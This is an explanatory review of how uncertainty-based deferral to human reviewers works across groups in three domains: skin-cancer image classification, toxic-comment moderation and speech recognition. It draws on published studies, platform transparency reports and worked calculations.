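*Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) tested deferral on 92,092 images from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). The images came from 17 named institutions and many anonymous contributors. About 90 per cent were dermoscopic, meaning they were taken through a lighted magnifier that reduces reflections from the skin. The researchers set aside 3,289 images with no firm diagnosis and kept 5,920 of the others for testing, about 30 per cent of them malignant.

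They compared five ways of estimating uncertainty, all built on the same basic network:

- MC Dropout runs the network five times with random units switched off.
- DropConnect does the same with random connections.
- Flipout draws the network's internal weights from learned probability distributions on each of five runs.
- Deep Ensembles trains five separate copies and compares their answers.
- DUQ runs once and measures how far an image lies from the typical example of each class.

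Uncertainty for every method was the entropy of the final prediction, −Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* ln *p<sub>k</sub>*, where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability given to answer *k*. With two answers, entropy is zero when one has a probability of 1, about 0.33 when the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, and about 0.69 when they are equal. Deferring the cases with the highest entropy is then the same as deferring those below a confidence threshold.

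When Deep Ensembles classified every test image as malignant or non-malignant, it got 7.4 per cent wrong. When it deferred the least certain 20 per cent, it got 2.5 per cent of the rest wrong. Of the roughly 438 errors it would make without deferral, about 320 are among the 1,184 deferred images, and the other 118 are among the images it was confident enough to classify. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* reports a similar result from a simulation, in which accuracy rose from 92.4 to 98.2 per cent when the program referred a fifth of cases.

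Deep Ensembles would have correctly classified about 73 per cent of the images it deferred, so a reviewer would have to beat that accuracy to reduce errors. Koole and colleagues did not ask clinicians to review the deferred images. An earlier simulation, *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, assumed that dermatologists were right 60 to 80 per cent of the time. That range comes from different images, but if it applied here, the weakest reviewers would add about 154 errors and the strongest would remove about 83. These totals count a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, although few patients would consider them equally bad.

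The five methods largely agreed on which images were difficult. Correlations between pairs of uncertainty rankings ranged from 0.54 to 0.91, so switching methods would often leave the same patients in the queue. Uncertainty scores were also higher under all five methods for the 3,289 images without a firm diagnosis. For Deep Ensembles, average entropy was 0.39 on those images and 0.16 on the ordinary test images. This is good evidence that the scores reflect real difficulty, because the diagnoses came from the contributing institutions, not the models.

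But some of the uncertainty may come from how a clinic takes its pictures. Every method had its highest average entropy and lowest accuracy on images from the Royal Prince Alfred Hospital, which have a white background instead of the black one in images from other sources. When the researchers replaced white with black in 16 of these images, the average entropy of the malignant-or-not prediction fell for all five methods. Sixteen images are too few to be conclusive, but a single threshold might send more of one hospital's patients to review partly because of the background in their images.

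### Errors that deferral misses

Koole and colleagues also examined the errors the models shared. They judged how difficult an image was for one method by counting how many of the other four misclassified it. Average entropy rose with this count but dropped when all four were wrong, and overconfidence was highest on those images. A policy of deferring uncertain cases therefore tends to let through the ones that the models get wrong most consistently. Koole and colleagues argue that a different threshold would not fix this. The five methods share a basic network and training data, so their agreement on a wrong answer is weaker evidence of a misleading image than agreement among five unrelated systems would be.

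One possible cause is a misleading cue, like the tubes in the chest X-rays that Jones and colleagues studied. Almost all the non-malignant images with very low entropy showed a measurement marker placed by a clinician. The models seem to have learned to associate the marker with harmless lesions. But clinicians measure lesions that look worth measuring, so a confident "non-malignant" prediction on a marked lesion could be a missed cancer. The researchers noticed this pattern by looking at the images and did not measure its effect.

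The test images also came from the same sources as the training images, so the results are probably better than they would be in a new clinic. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 competition in which the best program's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across diagnoses) fell from 82.0 per cent on familiar images to 58.8 per cent on images closer to clinical practice. Diagnoses missing from the training data were especially hard.

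*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) tested whether programs could flag such unfamiliar conditions and broke the results down by skin type. This is close to a test of deferral by skin type, but it measures how well a program separates unfamiliar conditions from familiar ones, not how many patients it would defer. A varied ensemble of models improved the AUROC for this task in all four skin-type groups, including by 17 percentage points for types V and VI. But those types were rare in the data, and the researchers warn against firm conclusions.

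### Lower uncertainty on darker skin

In the test by Koole and colleagues, images of darker skin had lower average entropy than images of lighter skin. A single threshold would therefore probably defer fewer images of darker skin, which might look like good performance on them.

The more likely explanation is that the images of dark skin were nearly all benign. Entropy was lowest on clearly benign lesions and highest on melanoma and an ambiguous category called "Other". The test set contained at least 100 images of each skin type, but only three to six malignant ones for types IV and V and effectively none for type VI.

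The mix of cases affects the deferral rate. Suppose a program defers 5 per cent of benign lesions and 40 per cent of malignant ones, regardless of skin type. It defers 15.5 per cent of a group in which 30 per cent of lesions are malignant, but only about 6 per cent of a group in which 3 per cent are. If it instead confidently called every cancer in the second group benign, its deferral rate for that group would drop only to about 5 per cent, even though it had detected none of the cancers.

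A handful of cancers is also too few to measure the failure directly. If a program detects five of six cancers, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to nearly 100 per cent. Koole and colleagues call a detection rate based on six images statistically meaningless, and say they cannot extend their deferral results to darker skin without new data.

### Prediction sets by skin type

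Other researchers have measured uncertainty by skin type using prediction sets, which here are lists of possible skin conditions. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021) used Fitzpatrick 17k, a set of 16,577 photographs of 114 conditions from two dermatology atlases. It compared methods that use one cut-off for everyone with methods that use a separate cut-off for each skin type. The separate cut-offs aim to make the lists include the true condition equally often for every skin type.

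With a target of 90 per cent, separate cut-offs made coverage slightly more equal but list length much less equal. For one method, an index of the differences in coverage between skin types fell from 0.026 to 0.024, while the same index for list length rose from 3.5 to 9.7. Lu and colleagues suggest that lists were longer for type I because malignant conditions made up 15.4 per cent of its images, compared with 9.6 per cent for type VI, and longer for type VI because it accounted for only about 4 per cent of the collection.

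In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025), Kaur, Jordan and Alaa tried to improve coverage without using skin type. Their method adjusts the cut-off for each image according to the program's confidence and a "trust score". The trust score is the distance from the image to the nearest training example of any other condition, divided by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted condition. A low score means that a confident prediction may be wrong.

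| Method | Overall set coverage | Set coverage in the worst-served group | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 90% | 86% | 27.3 |
| Separate cut-off for each group | 90% | 86% | 27.5 |
| Trust score | 90% | 87% | 30.2 |

The improvement in the worst-served group is no larger than the standard error of one percentage point, so it may be due to chance. Kaur and colleagues do not report list length by skin type.

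The effect of a longer list on a patient depends on the clinic's referral rule. If the clinic refers everyone whose list has more than one condition, it would refer almost everybody in a group whose lists average 27 conditions. If it refers everyone whose list includes a malignant condition, longer lists lead to more referrals of harmless lesions but fewer missed cancers. Extra referrals are easier to justify when a group has more cancer, as type I does in this collection, than when the program has seen too few examples of that group's skin. In the second case, patients with type VI skin might wait for a dermatologist because of a gap in the training data, and the dermatologist may also be less accurate on dark skin. Equal coverage does not guarantee equal results. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found that equal coverage made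 the decisions of people who used the lists more unequal.

*Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025) tested classifiers that use Derm Foundation, a Google model pretrained on skin images. The classifiers produced lists of possible diagnoses, which were meant to include the correct one 80 per cent of the time. Most lists contained one or two diagnoses for a collection of mostly white patients and several for a collection of Asian patients. This difference is weak evidence about skin tone because the classifier for the first collection chose among eight diagnoses and the classifier for the second chose among twelve, which would tend to produce longer lists even for the same patients. Ethnicity is also a poor measure of skin tone, and Pham and colleagues advise against using broad racial or ethnic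 categories as a substitute for pigmentation.

### Why measurements of skin tone disagree

Any deferral rate by skin type depends on how researchers assign the types. Fitzpatrick's scale originally described how skin reacts to sunlight, which a photograph does not show. For the Fitzpatrick 17k dataset, a team assigned types by looking at the pictures. Observers often differ by one type. In *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, an AI system and a dermatologist chose the same type for 45.7 per cent of 129 images and were within one type for 90.7 per cent.

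Many collections have no skin-type labels, so researchers estimate skin tone from the pixels with the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((*L* − 50) / *b*) × 180/π.

*L* is lightness on a scale from 0 to 100, and *b* is positive for yellowish colours and negative for bluish ones. A larger angle means lighter skin. With *L* = 70 and *b* = 15, the angle is 53 degrees, which falls in one of the two lightest categories. If poor lighting reduces *L* to 55, the angle drops to 18 degrees, and the same skin falls in one of the three darkest categories.

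*Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues, 2023) compared methods based on this angle, using 10,015 images from a popular ISIC collection. One method used a neural network to find healthy skin and took its median colour. Another measured eight small patches near the edge of the image and kept the lightest result. The second method assigned the lightest category to every image that the first had placed in the two darkest. Hair, shadows and the lesion itself can distort the measurement.

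If a picture has a bluish tint, *b* is negative and the ordinary arctangent gives a negative angle, which counts as very dark skin. A version that accounts for the signs of its inputs gives an angle above 90 degrees, which counts as very light. Changing the function alone moved about 21.6 per cent of the images from a darker category to the lightest.

The choice of method for assigning skin types also changed the conclusion about fairness. Kalb and colleagues applied three versions to the same model's predictions. With the first, accuracy declined from type I to type IV. With the second, it was lowest for types I and VI. With the third, it was lowest for type I and generally rose as skin became darker. Only eight images counted as type IV or darker under both the first and third versions. A dermatologist reviewed those eight and judged that they probably showed type III or lighter, so the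 collection may contain no dark skin.

Skin tone categories can also hide differences within a group. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) argue for measuring skin tone on a continuous scale. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) found that accuracy tended to be higher for skin tones with more training images, and that people with unusual tones were at risk of lower accuracy even within a majority category.

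The records used to check a program may also be less reliable for dark skin. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examined notes about visible signs such as redness. Among images of the same disease, the odds that annotators had recorded redness on dark skin were about a sixth of the odds on light skin. A model trained on the notes reproduced much of this difference, although it had no information about skin type. A method for finding doubtful labels also flagged notes about pale patches roughly three times as often on dark skin as on light skin. These flags concern labels, not patients, but similar problems in diagnoses would distort any count of confident errors.

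### The number of cancers a test would need

Fitzpatrick 17k is one of the larger sources of images of dark skin. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* reports that it has 2,168 images of skin types V and VI, the two darkest, and the malignancy rates that Lu and colleagues report imply that about 208 of these are malignant. Kaur and colleagues kept 15 per cent of the collection for evaluation, which would leave about 31 malignant images of these types. By a standard calculation, a test needs about 290 cancers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between deferral rates of 20 and 30 per cent. Confident errors are rarer than deferrals, so comparing them reliably would probably take more cancers.

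Pooling other collections would not easily make up the shortfall. *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets* reviewed 54 public collections and found that they seldom report skin type. Pham and colleagues found few studies that report diagnostic failures by skin type, and limited data on uncommon cancers. In PROVE-AI, a study that tested a melanoma program on new patients, 96 per cent of the 435 participants were white. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, another recent review, still recommends reporting error rates and calibration for each skin type.

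Part of the shortage reflects how rare melanoma is on dark skin. Kalb and colleagues cite figures showing it is 23 times as common in white patients as in black patients. But they also cite five-year survival after surgery of 73 per cent for black patients and 88 per cent for white patients, so a confident error or a long wait may be especially dangerous for the patients least represented in these collections.

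## Tests on stored online comments

Abusive comments are much easier to collect than pictures of rare cancers, so researchers can test deferral on far more of them. But unlike a diagnosis, which mainly affects one patient, a decision about a comment affects its author, the people it mentions and everyone who reads it.

### Remove, leave up or queue

A moderation program gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the comment is abusive. The platform can remove comments with high scores, leave up those with low scores and queue the rest for a moderator. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) gives the two kinds of mistake different costs, *C<sub>fn</sub>* for an abusive comment left up and *C<sub>fp</sub>* for a wrongful removal, and sets the cost of a review at *C<sub>h</sub>*. These costs give two thresholds, whereas a single cost of error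 gave one. If *p* is the probability that a comment is abusive, the platform minimizes expected cost by leaving the comment up when *p* is below *C<sub>h</sub>*/*C<sub>fn</sub>*, removing it when *p* is above 1 − *C<sub>h</sub>*/*C<sub>fp</sub>*, and queuing it in between.

Suppose a review costs 1, a wrongful removal 5 and an abusive comment left up 10. The platform should leave up comments that score below 0.10, remove those above 0.80 and queue the rest for review. If a review cost more than about 3.3, the platform would save money by never asking a moderator.

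*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the American company Zefr, set the cost of a mistake at the revenue lost when dissatisfied customers leave. Harm to a post's author or to the target of abuse therefore counted only if it drove customers away. A review cost about 64 per cent as much as a mistake. At that price, the best cut-off was near 0.5, so the system queued a post for review only if its own decision was about as likely to be wrong as right.

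When moderators can read only a fixed share of comments, the platform also has to decide which ones to send them. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared sending the comments with the highest toxicity scores, a common practice, with sending those whose scores were closest to 0.5. They measured "review efficiency", the share of reviewed comments that the program would have got wrong. If moderators never make mistakes, then

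combined accuracy = program's accuracy + (share reviewed × review efficiency).

A program that is right 95 per cent of the time reaches 98 per cent if moderators review a tenth of the comments and correct the roughly 30 per cent of those that it got wrong. Sending moderators the uncertain comments raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, although sending the most toxic ones worked about as well when moderators could read a large share. Reviewing the most toxic comments mainly protects commenters from wrongful removal and may leave more abuse online, while reviewing the uncertain ones treats the two kinds of mistake more evenly.

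These results come from a simulation in which the moderator was always right. The programs learned from Wikipedia discussions and then classified Civil Comments, a collection of comments from about 50 English-language news sites. The standard program's AUROC, the probability that it scores a toxic comment above a harmless one, fell from 0.97 to 0.78.

### Authors, people mentioned and readers

A wrongful removal silences the author and deprives readers of the comment. An abusive comment left up harms the people it mentions and may upset other readers. When a comment is waiting for a moderator, who is harmed depends on whether the platform hides it in the meantime. Hiding it makes the author wait, while leaving it up exposes the people mentioned and other readers to any abuse for longer. A high deferral rate for comments about Muslims could therefore mean that people who write about Muslims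 are silenced for longer, or that Muslims are exposed to abuse for longer.

Most public collections of comments record which groups a comment mentions, but not which groups its writer belongs to. In Civil Comments, raters marked whether each comment was toxic and which groups it mentioned. The tests described here include no information about who wrote the comments, so a comment that mentions white people could have been written by anyone.

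Readers have received less attention. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) simulates how panels with different members would moderate the same comments, for instance by removing a comment when three of five members object. It measures how much toxicity remains visible to each group of readers, by that group's own ratings. Gaps in who sat on the panels left some groups less protected than others. The simulation captured only 69 to 81 per cent of the observed differences between groups in how often they removed the most toxic comments, so it is a rough guide to the size of the effect.

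### Deferral on comments about different groups

Surana has published the most direct test of unequal deferral on comments. The test used 200,000 comments from Civil Comments: 160,000 to train a small language model, 20,000 to tune it and 20,000 to test it. About 8 per cent were toxic. The confidence score was the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, where *p* was the model's estimated probability that a comment was toxic, so the same threshold applied to removing a comment and leaving it up.

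With standard training, the model got 5.35 per cent of the test comments wrong. When it deferred the 30 per cent with the lowest confidence, it got only 0.75 per cent of the rest wrong. The roughly 6,000 deferred comments contained about 965 of its 1,070 errors. Moderators would have to read about six comments to find each mistake. They would reduce the total number of errors only if they judged more than 84 per cent of the deferred comments correctly.

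The improvement was much smaller for comments that mentioned white people. The last four columns below show how many percentage points higher the error rate was for comments that mentioned each group than for comments that mentioned no group.

| Share deferred | Error rate, all automated comments | White people | Muslims | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.35% | 19.9 | 9.3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
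| 10% | 2.41% | 13.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 1.26% | 13.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| 30% | 0.75% | 11.4 | 3.7 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The gaps for women and men almost disappeared, and the gap for Muslims nearly closed before widening a little. For white people the gap shrank by less than half. Without deferral, the model got roughly a quarter of the comments about white people wrong, about five times its error rate on comments that mentioned no group. With 30 per cent deferred, it still got about 12 per cent of the automated ones wrong, which was more than 15 times the rate for comments that mentioned no group. (Surana's text puts this group's error rate at 14 per cent or more at every level of deferral, but the published gaps imply the lower figure.)

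The gap remained because the model made these errors with high confidence. Abusive comments often name a group, so the model had learned to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse. Surana's examples include the harmless comment "His skin is white like the Clintons", which the model classified as toxic with a score of 0.91.

However, other figures in the same paper suggest that most of the errors left after deferral were abusive comments that the model had confidently classified as harmless. The model misclassified 5 per cent of the comments it deferred between the 20 and 30 per cent levels, so the confidence threshold by then was probably around 0.95. Only one harmless comment about white people (0.5 per cent) had a toxicity score above 0.9. The inference therefore holds unless the model deferred nearly all the comments about white people. A platform would leave the abusive comments up without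 review, which would harm the people mentioned and the readers. Most of the harmless comments that the model mistook for abuse would go to a moderator, and the people who wrote them might have to wait.

Surana does not report what share of the comments about each group the model deferred, but the error rates allow a rough estimate for comments about Muslims. Raising the threshold can't create new errors among the automated comments, so the error rate on comments about Muslims could rise from about 2 to about 4 per cent, as the table implies for the last step, only if the model deferred about half of those remaining. It deferred only an eighth of all remaining comments in that step. If the figures are correct and one threshold applied to everyone, comments about Muslims got fairly reliable automated decisions but went to review far more often than others.

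The groups were small, ranging from 83 comments that mentioned Jewish people to 566 that mentioned women. Only 276 mentioned white people and 247 mentioned Muslims, so a few comments could noticeably change a gap. Surana gives no margins of error for the gaps under deferral.

### Attempts to repair the scores

The model's confidence was well calibrated overall, with an average difference of 1.3 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The difference was 1 point for comments that mentioned no group, 8.7 for those about white people and 14.4 for those about Jewish people. Small samples probably explain part of this variation. Surana sorted the comments into 15 confidence bands, and with only 83 comments, chance alone would produce a sizeable difference in many bands.

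Rescaling all the scores by a single number did not help, because the best number left them unchanged. Setting a separate cut-off between toxic and harmless for each group barely reduced the gap for white people, from 19.9 to 19.7 points, and increased the gap for Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2 points.

Surana also trained a second model that gave more weight to comments from rare groups. It was better at ranking harmless comments about a group below toxic comments that mentioned no group. For white people, it ranked such pairs correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the standard model. But its error gap for white people rose to 21.7 points, and its confidence became less reliable for every group. It also gave a toxicity score above 0.99 to 3.8 per cent of the harmless comments about white people and 4.3 per cent of those about gay and lesbian people. The standard model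 scored none of them that high. A platform that automatically removes comments scoring above 0.99 would delete these without review, so the attempt to make the model fairer moved some of the harm to the people who wrote them.

### Conflicting results for Group DRO

The third model was trained with Group DRO, which is meant to minimise error for the worst-served group. Its error rate rose as it deferred more comments, so its confidence was a misleading guide to which decisions were right. Jones and colleagues had found that deferral helped every group after Group DRO training, in tests on five datasets that included Civil Comments.

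The conflict is smaller than it looks, because in the earlier experiments Group DRO had already made accuracy similar across groups before any deferral. In Surana's test, the gap for white people was 20.5 points with Group DRO and 19.9 with standard training. Group DRO reduced the gap for black people only from 16.7 to 14.7 points and for Muslims only from 9.3 to 7.0.

The likely reason is that training barely shifted weight to the smaller groups. Group DRO raises a group's weight after each batch according to the model's loss on that group, and Surana had slowed these adjustments to a tenth of their original speed. Comments that mentioned no group made up 91 per cent of the test comments and still held 83 per cent of the weight, so the balance was not very different from that of ordinary training. Surana also divided the comments into many small groups, whereas Jones and colleagues used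 four large ones, based on whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Christianity.

Surana's result therefore shows that Group DRO can fail to close the gaps and also make the confidence scores unreliable, not that deferral fails once the gaps are closed. An operator who didn't check each group's error rate before turning on deferral would miss this.

### Dialect and the author's side

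Research on dialect comes closer to measuring the burden on authors. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that raters had more often labelled tweets in African American English as toxic in widely used collections, and that models trained on those collections learned the same pattern. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts that the models were up to twice as likely to label tweets by self-identified African Americans as offensive. Raters who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so part of the problem lay in the ratings. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found a similar bias in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets.

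Raters' beliefs explain part of the pattern. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. The rater's own race made no difference to these ratings.

The problem has persisted in at least one widely used model. Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that the model's toxicity scores were on average 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English. In the earlier example with cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.80, that ratio would raise a post's score from 0.08 to 0.14, and its author would have to wait for a moderator. It would raise another post's score from 0.45 to 0.81, and the platform would remove that post without the review it would otherwise have had.

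Deferral offers little protection against biased labels. If raters consistently call a harmless phrase offensive, a model can learn to make the same mistake with high confidence, and a test that uses the same raters' labels will count its decisions as correct. Kivlichan and colleagues give a similar warning about reclaimed slurs and posts that quote abuse to oppose it. They tried a training method meant to reduce reliance on misleading cues, but it made the model's uncertainty less useful for finding its errors.

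### Comments on which people disagree

The labels also hide disagreement among raters, so some of the errors in such tests are cases on which reasonable people differ. Surana counted a comment in Civil Comments as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. A comment that 45 per cent of raters found toxic therefore counts as non-toxic, and removing it counts as an error.

A program's confidence may not identify these cases. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments from the same collection, chosen to include many disputed ones. The model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying the quarter of comments on which raters disagreed most. When it gave a comment a toxicity score of 0.97, an average of only 49 per cent of raters agreed that the comment was toxic. Many of the disputed comments were sarcastic or used coded language.

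The model did better when Yadav also asked it six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and measured how uncertain the answers were. For the disputed quarter, the AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.75. But the model's ordinary confidence still better predicted which automatic decisions would be serious mistakes. A platform therefore has to choose whether to send its moderators the comments that people dispute or those where a mistake would be most serious. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) takes the first approach. Its method compares the conclusions and reasoning of several AI agents, and finds disputed comments better than methods that measure only the amount of disagreement, though human moderators have not yet tested it.

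Yadav points out that a moderator's decision on a disputed comment may settle who is responsible for it without revealing an objectively right answer. Groups whose posts are often disputed may therefore wait longer without getting more accurate decisions.

### What platforms report in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish data on their moderation twice a year, including how accurate their automated systems are in each official EU language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in a common format, which cover the second half of 2025.

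Most of the eight platforms reported nearly perfect performance, but the measures need careful interpretation. Facebook rounded its accuracy to 100 per cent, which is easy to achieve when almost all posts are harmless. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that really broke the rules, was 96 per cent, but its recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flagged, was only 52 per cent. Low recall mainly harms readers and the people mentioned in posts, while low precision mainly harms authors. YouTube's figures are hard to interpret because it reported a recall of 0.15 per cent for users' posts and 99.96 per cent for advertisements.

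The breakdown by language was incomplete. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, and X gave them for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. A Russian speaker in Latvia cannot tell from TikTok's figures whether its system makes more mistakes in Russian than in Latvian. A breakdown by official EU language would not show this either, because Russian is not one of them.

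The reports also list moderators by language, but the numbers are hard to compare. A moderator who speaks several languages can be counted more than once. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, listed all its moderators as proficient in English, and YouTube reported 6,024 whose work was not tied to any language. X listed slightly more moderators proficient in English than it had in total.

Even an accurate count would not show how long speakers of a language wait unless it were combined with the number of posts in that language that need review. *Trading nuance for scale?* notes that platforms do not have to report the language of the posts they moderate. It also finds that manual moderation often takes longer than automated moderation, so the missing information matters most to people whose posts go to a human moderator.

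It is unclear from the reports how many decisions are automatic. Trujillo and colleagues compared the reports with the EU's public database of moderation decisions, to which the eight platforms submitted 630 million entries for the same six months. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. Platforms and regulators discussed both sources at the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* on 2 December 2026.

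Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them without human review. If 97.6 per cent of the automatic removals were correct, as TikTok had reported for the previous six months, about 2.3 million were mistakes. TikTok's EU moderation staff had fallen from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738.

After an automatic removal, the author usually has to appeal to get the decision reconsidered. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed since the law took effect, so users had to contest about 50 million decisions before the platforms changed them. The 30 per cent is not the error rate of moderation as a whole, because people are more likely to appeal decisions that seem wrong, and some of the original decisions came from human moderators.

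Users can also ask an independent body to examine a platform's decision. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the centre accepts disputes about content that platforms left up as well as content they removed, so people who report abuse can use it too. Glismann (2026) reported in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* that the centre found more than 1,700 platform decisions to be wrong. In each case, someone had to notice the mistake and take the trouble to challenge it.

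## Speech recognition: tests on recordings and reports from speakers

A speech recogniser converts a recording into text, usually with a confidence score for each word. When confidence is low, a telephone service or voice assistant can ask the speaker to repeat themselves, transfer the call to a human agent or send the transcript to an editor. All three are forms of deferral, but they put the extra work on different people. Editors correct transcripts as part of their job, and a transferred caller mainly loses time in a queue. When the software asks for a repeat, the speaker does the work, and the same program has to recognise the same voice again.

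*Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues, 2026) cites the American taxi app Curb, which used speech recognition to cut transfers to live agents by 80 per cent. This figure doesn't show whether callers benefited. Some probably got a taxi without waiting for an agent, but others may have had one sent to the wrong address.

Some systems cut speakers off before the software can defer. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, describes systems that treat a long pause as the end of a sentence and so interrupt people who pause in the middle of one. These people have to start again, but a count of low-confidence cases would miss them.

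### Error rates by group

The standard measure is the word error rate, (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*, where *S* is the number of words the recogniser replaced, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added and *N* the number the person said. One replaced word and one added word in a ten-word sentence give a rate of 20 per cent.

Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested five commercial speech recognisers and found an average word error rate of 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*. They tested recognisers from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on 16 people from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. The average error rate was 15 per cent for white speakers, 20 per cent for African Americans, 21 per cent for members of the Yakama people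 and 23 per cent for Mexican Americans. Everyone read from the same word lists, so differences in vocabulary or grammar cannot explain the gaps. The researchers link many of the errors to pronunciation, such as keeping the vowels of "cot" and "caught" distinct.

These averages are imprecise because each group had only four speakers. The gap between African American and white speakers was 10 percentage points with Apple's recogniser, 2 with Amazon's and zero with IBM's. The researchers ran the tests in 2022, and all four companies may have changed their products since.

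Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues tested newer models on far more speech in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (April 2026). They compared nine models from three generations: one that converts sound directly to letters; three versions of OpenAI's Whisper, which learned language patterns from transcripts; and five that pass the sound to a large language model. One of their collections contains about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine models, and the difference from white speakers was statistically clear in eight.

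Language models did not consistently widen or narrow the racial gap, and the gap's apparent size depends on the measure. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5 per cent for Black speakers and 2.8 per cent for white speakers, a ratio of three to one. The oldest model had a ratio of 1.6 between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates, but its error rate for Black speakers was 41.6 per cent. If every error led to a request to repeat, Black speakers would get 8 or 9 requests per 100 words from the newer model and about 42 from the older one. Black speakers would therefore be much better off with the newer model, even though it would distribute the requests less equally.

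People who speak English as a second language face a similar gap. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found error rates 1.5 to 2 times as high for them as for native speakers, a clearer difference than between regional accents. But people with the same first language can differ widely. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), Whisper's error rate on sentences read aloud was 8.2 per cent for one woman whose first language was Arabic and 3.6 per cent for another. It was 1.6 per cent for a Hindi speaker and 0.6 per cent for an American.

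More training on accented speech can reduce these errors. In *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025) retrained two widely used models with a mixture of methods that included Group DRO, which concentrates on the worst-served group. The average error rate across 26 accents fell by about 59 per cent. Their comparisons imply that ordinary retraining would have reduced it by about 54 per cent, so the fairness methods contributed only a small part of the improvement.

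### Street names

Most of these tests count every word equally, although a mistake in an address matters more than a missing "the". Zhou and colleagues asked 78 people in the United States to record the sentence "I'm on ..." once for each of 29 San Francisco boulevards, then ran the 2,262 recordings through 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft. On average, the models got 44 per cent of the street names wrong, though the company Together AI reported 39 per cent in a post about the same recordings. The largest version of Whisper had a word error rate of 14 per cent on these sentences but got 27 per cent of the street names wrong.

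Accuracy averaged 64 per cent for the 19 people whose only primary language was English and 46 per cent for the 10 whose primary language was not English. Both groups were small, and the other 49 participants named English alongside another language. All participants could read English, and the researchers checked that the street names were recognisable in the recordings.

The difference in accuracy can lead to a larger difference in work. Suppose a taxi service always detected a mistaken street name and asked again, and each new attempt had the same chance of success. English speakers would then need 0.56 extra attempts per address on average, and people with another primary language would need 1.17, about twice as many. In practice the difference would probably be larger, since a recogniser that fails on someone's pronunciation once is likely to fail on it again.

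No service detects every mistake, so Zhou and colleagues also estimated how far from the intended street a taxi would end up if it went to the transcribed address. They entered the output of one small model, Whisper-Base, into Google Maps and measured the driving distance between the two. The distance averaged 1.26 miles for people whose primary language was English and 2.4 miles for other speakers, or roughly 5 and 10 minutes of city driving.

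The calculation leaves out 212 recordings, about 9 per cent of the total, for which the map found no location. A real service would probably question the caller about a street that does not exist, but not about a wrong street that does. The 212 cases are therefore close to deferrals, while the routing errors are mistakes that a map check would miss. Zhou and colleagues do not break down the 212 by language, so their results show which speakers would be sent further from the right address, but not which would have to repeat the address more often.

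They also estimate that San Francisco's taxi passengers could lose about 43,500 hours a year to such errors. They assume that 2,000 passengers order by voice every weekday and that nobody notices the wrong address before the taxi sets off, so the figure is better read as an illustration of scale than as a measurement.

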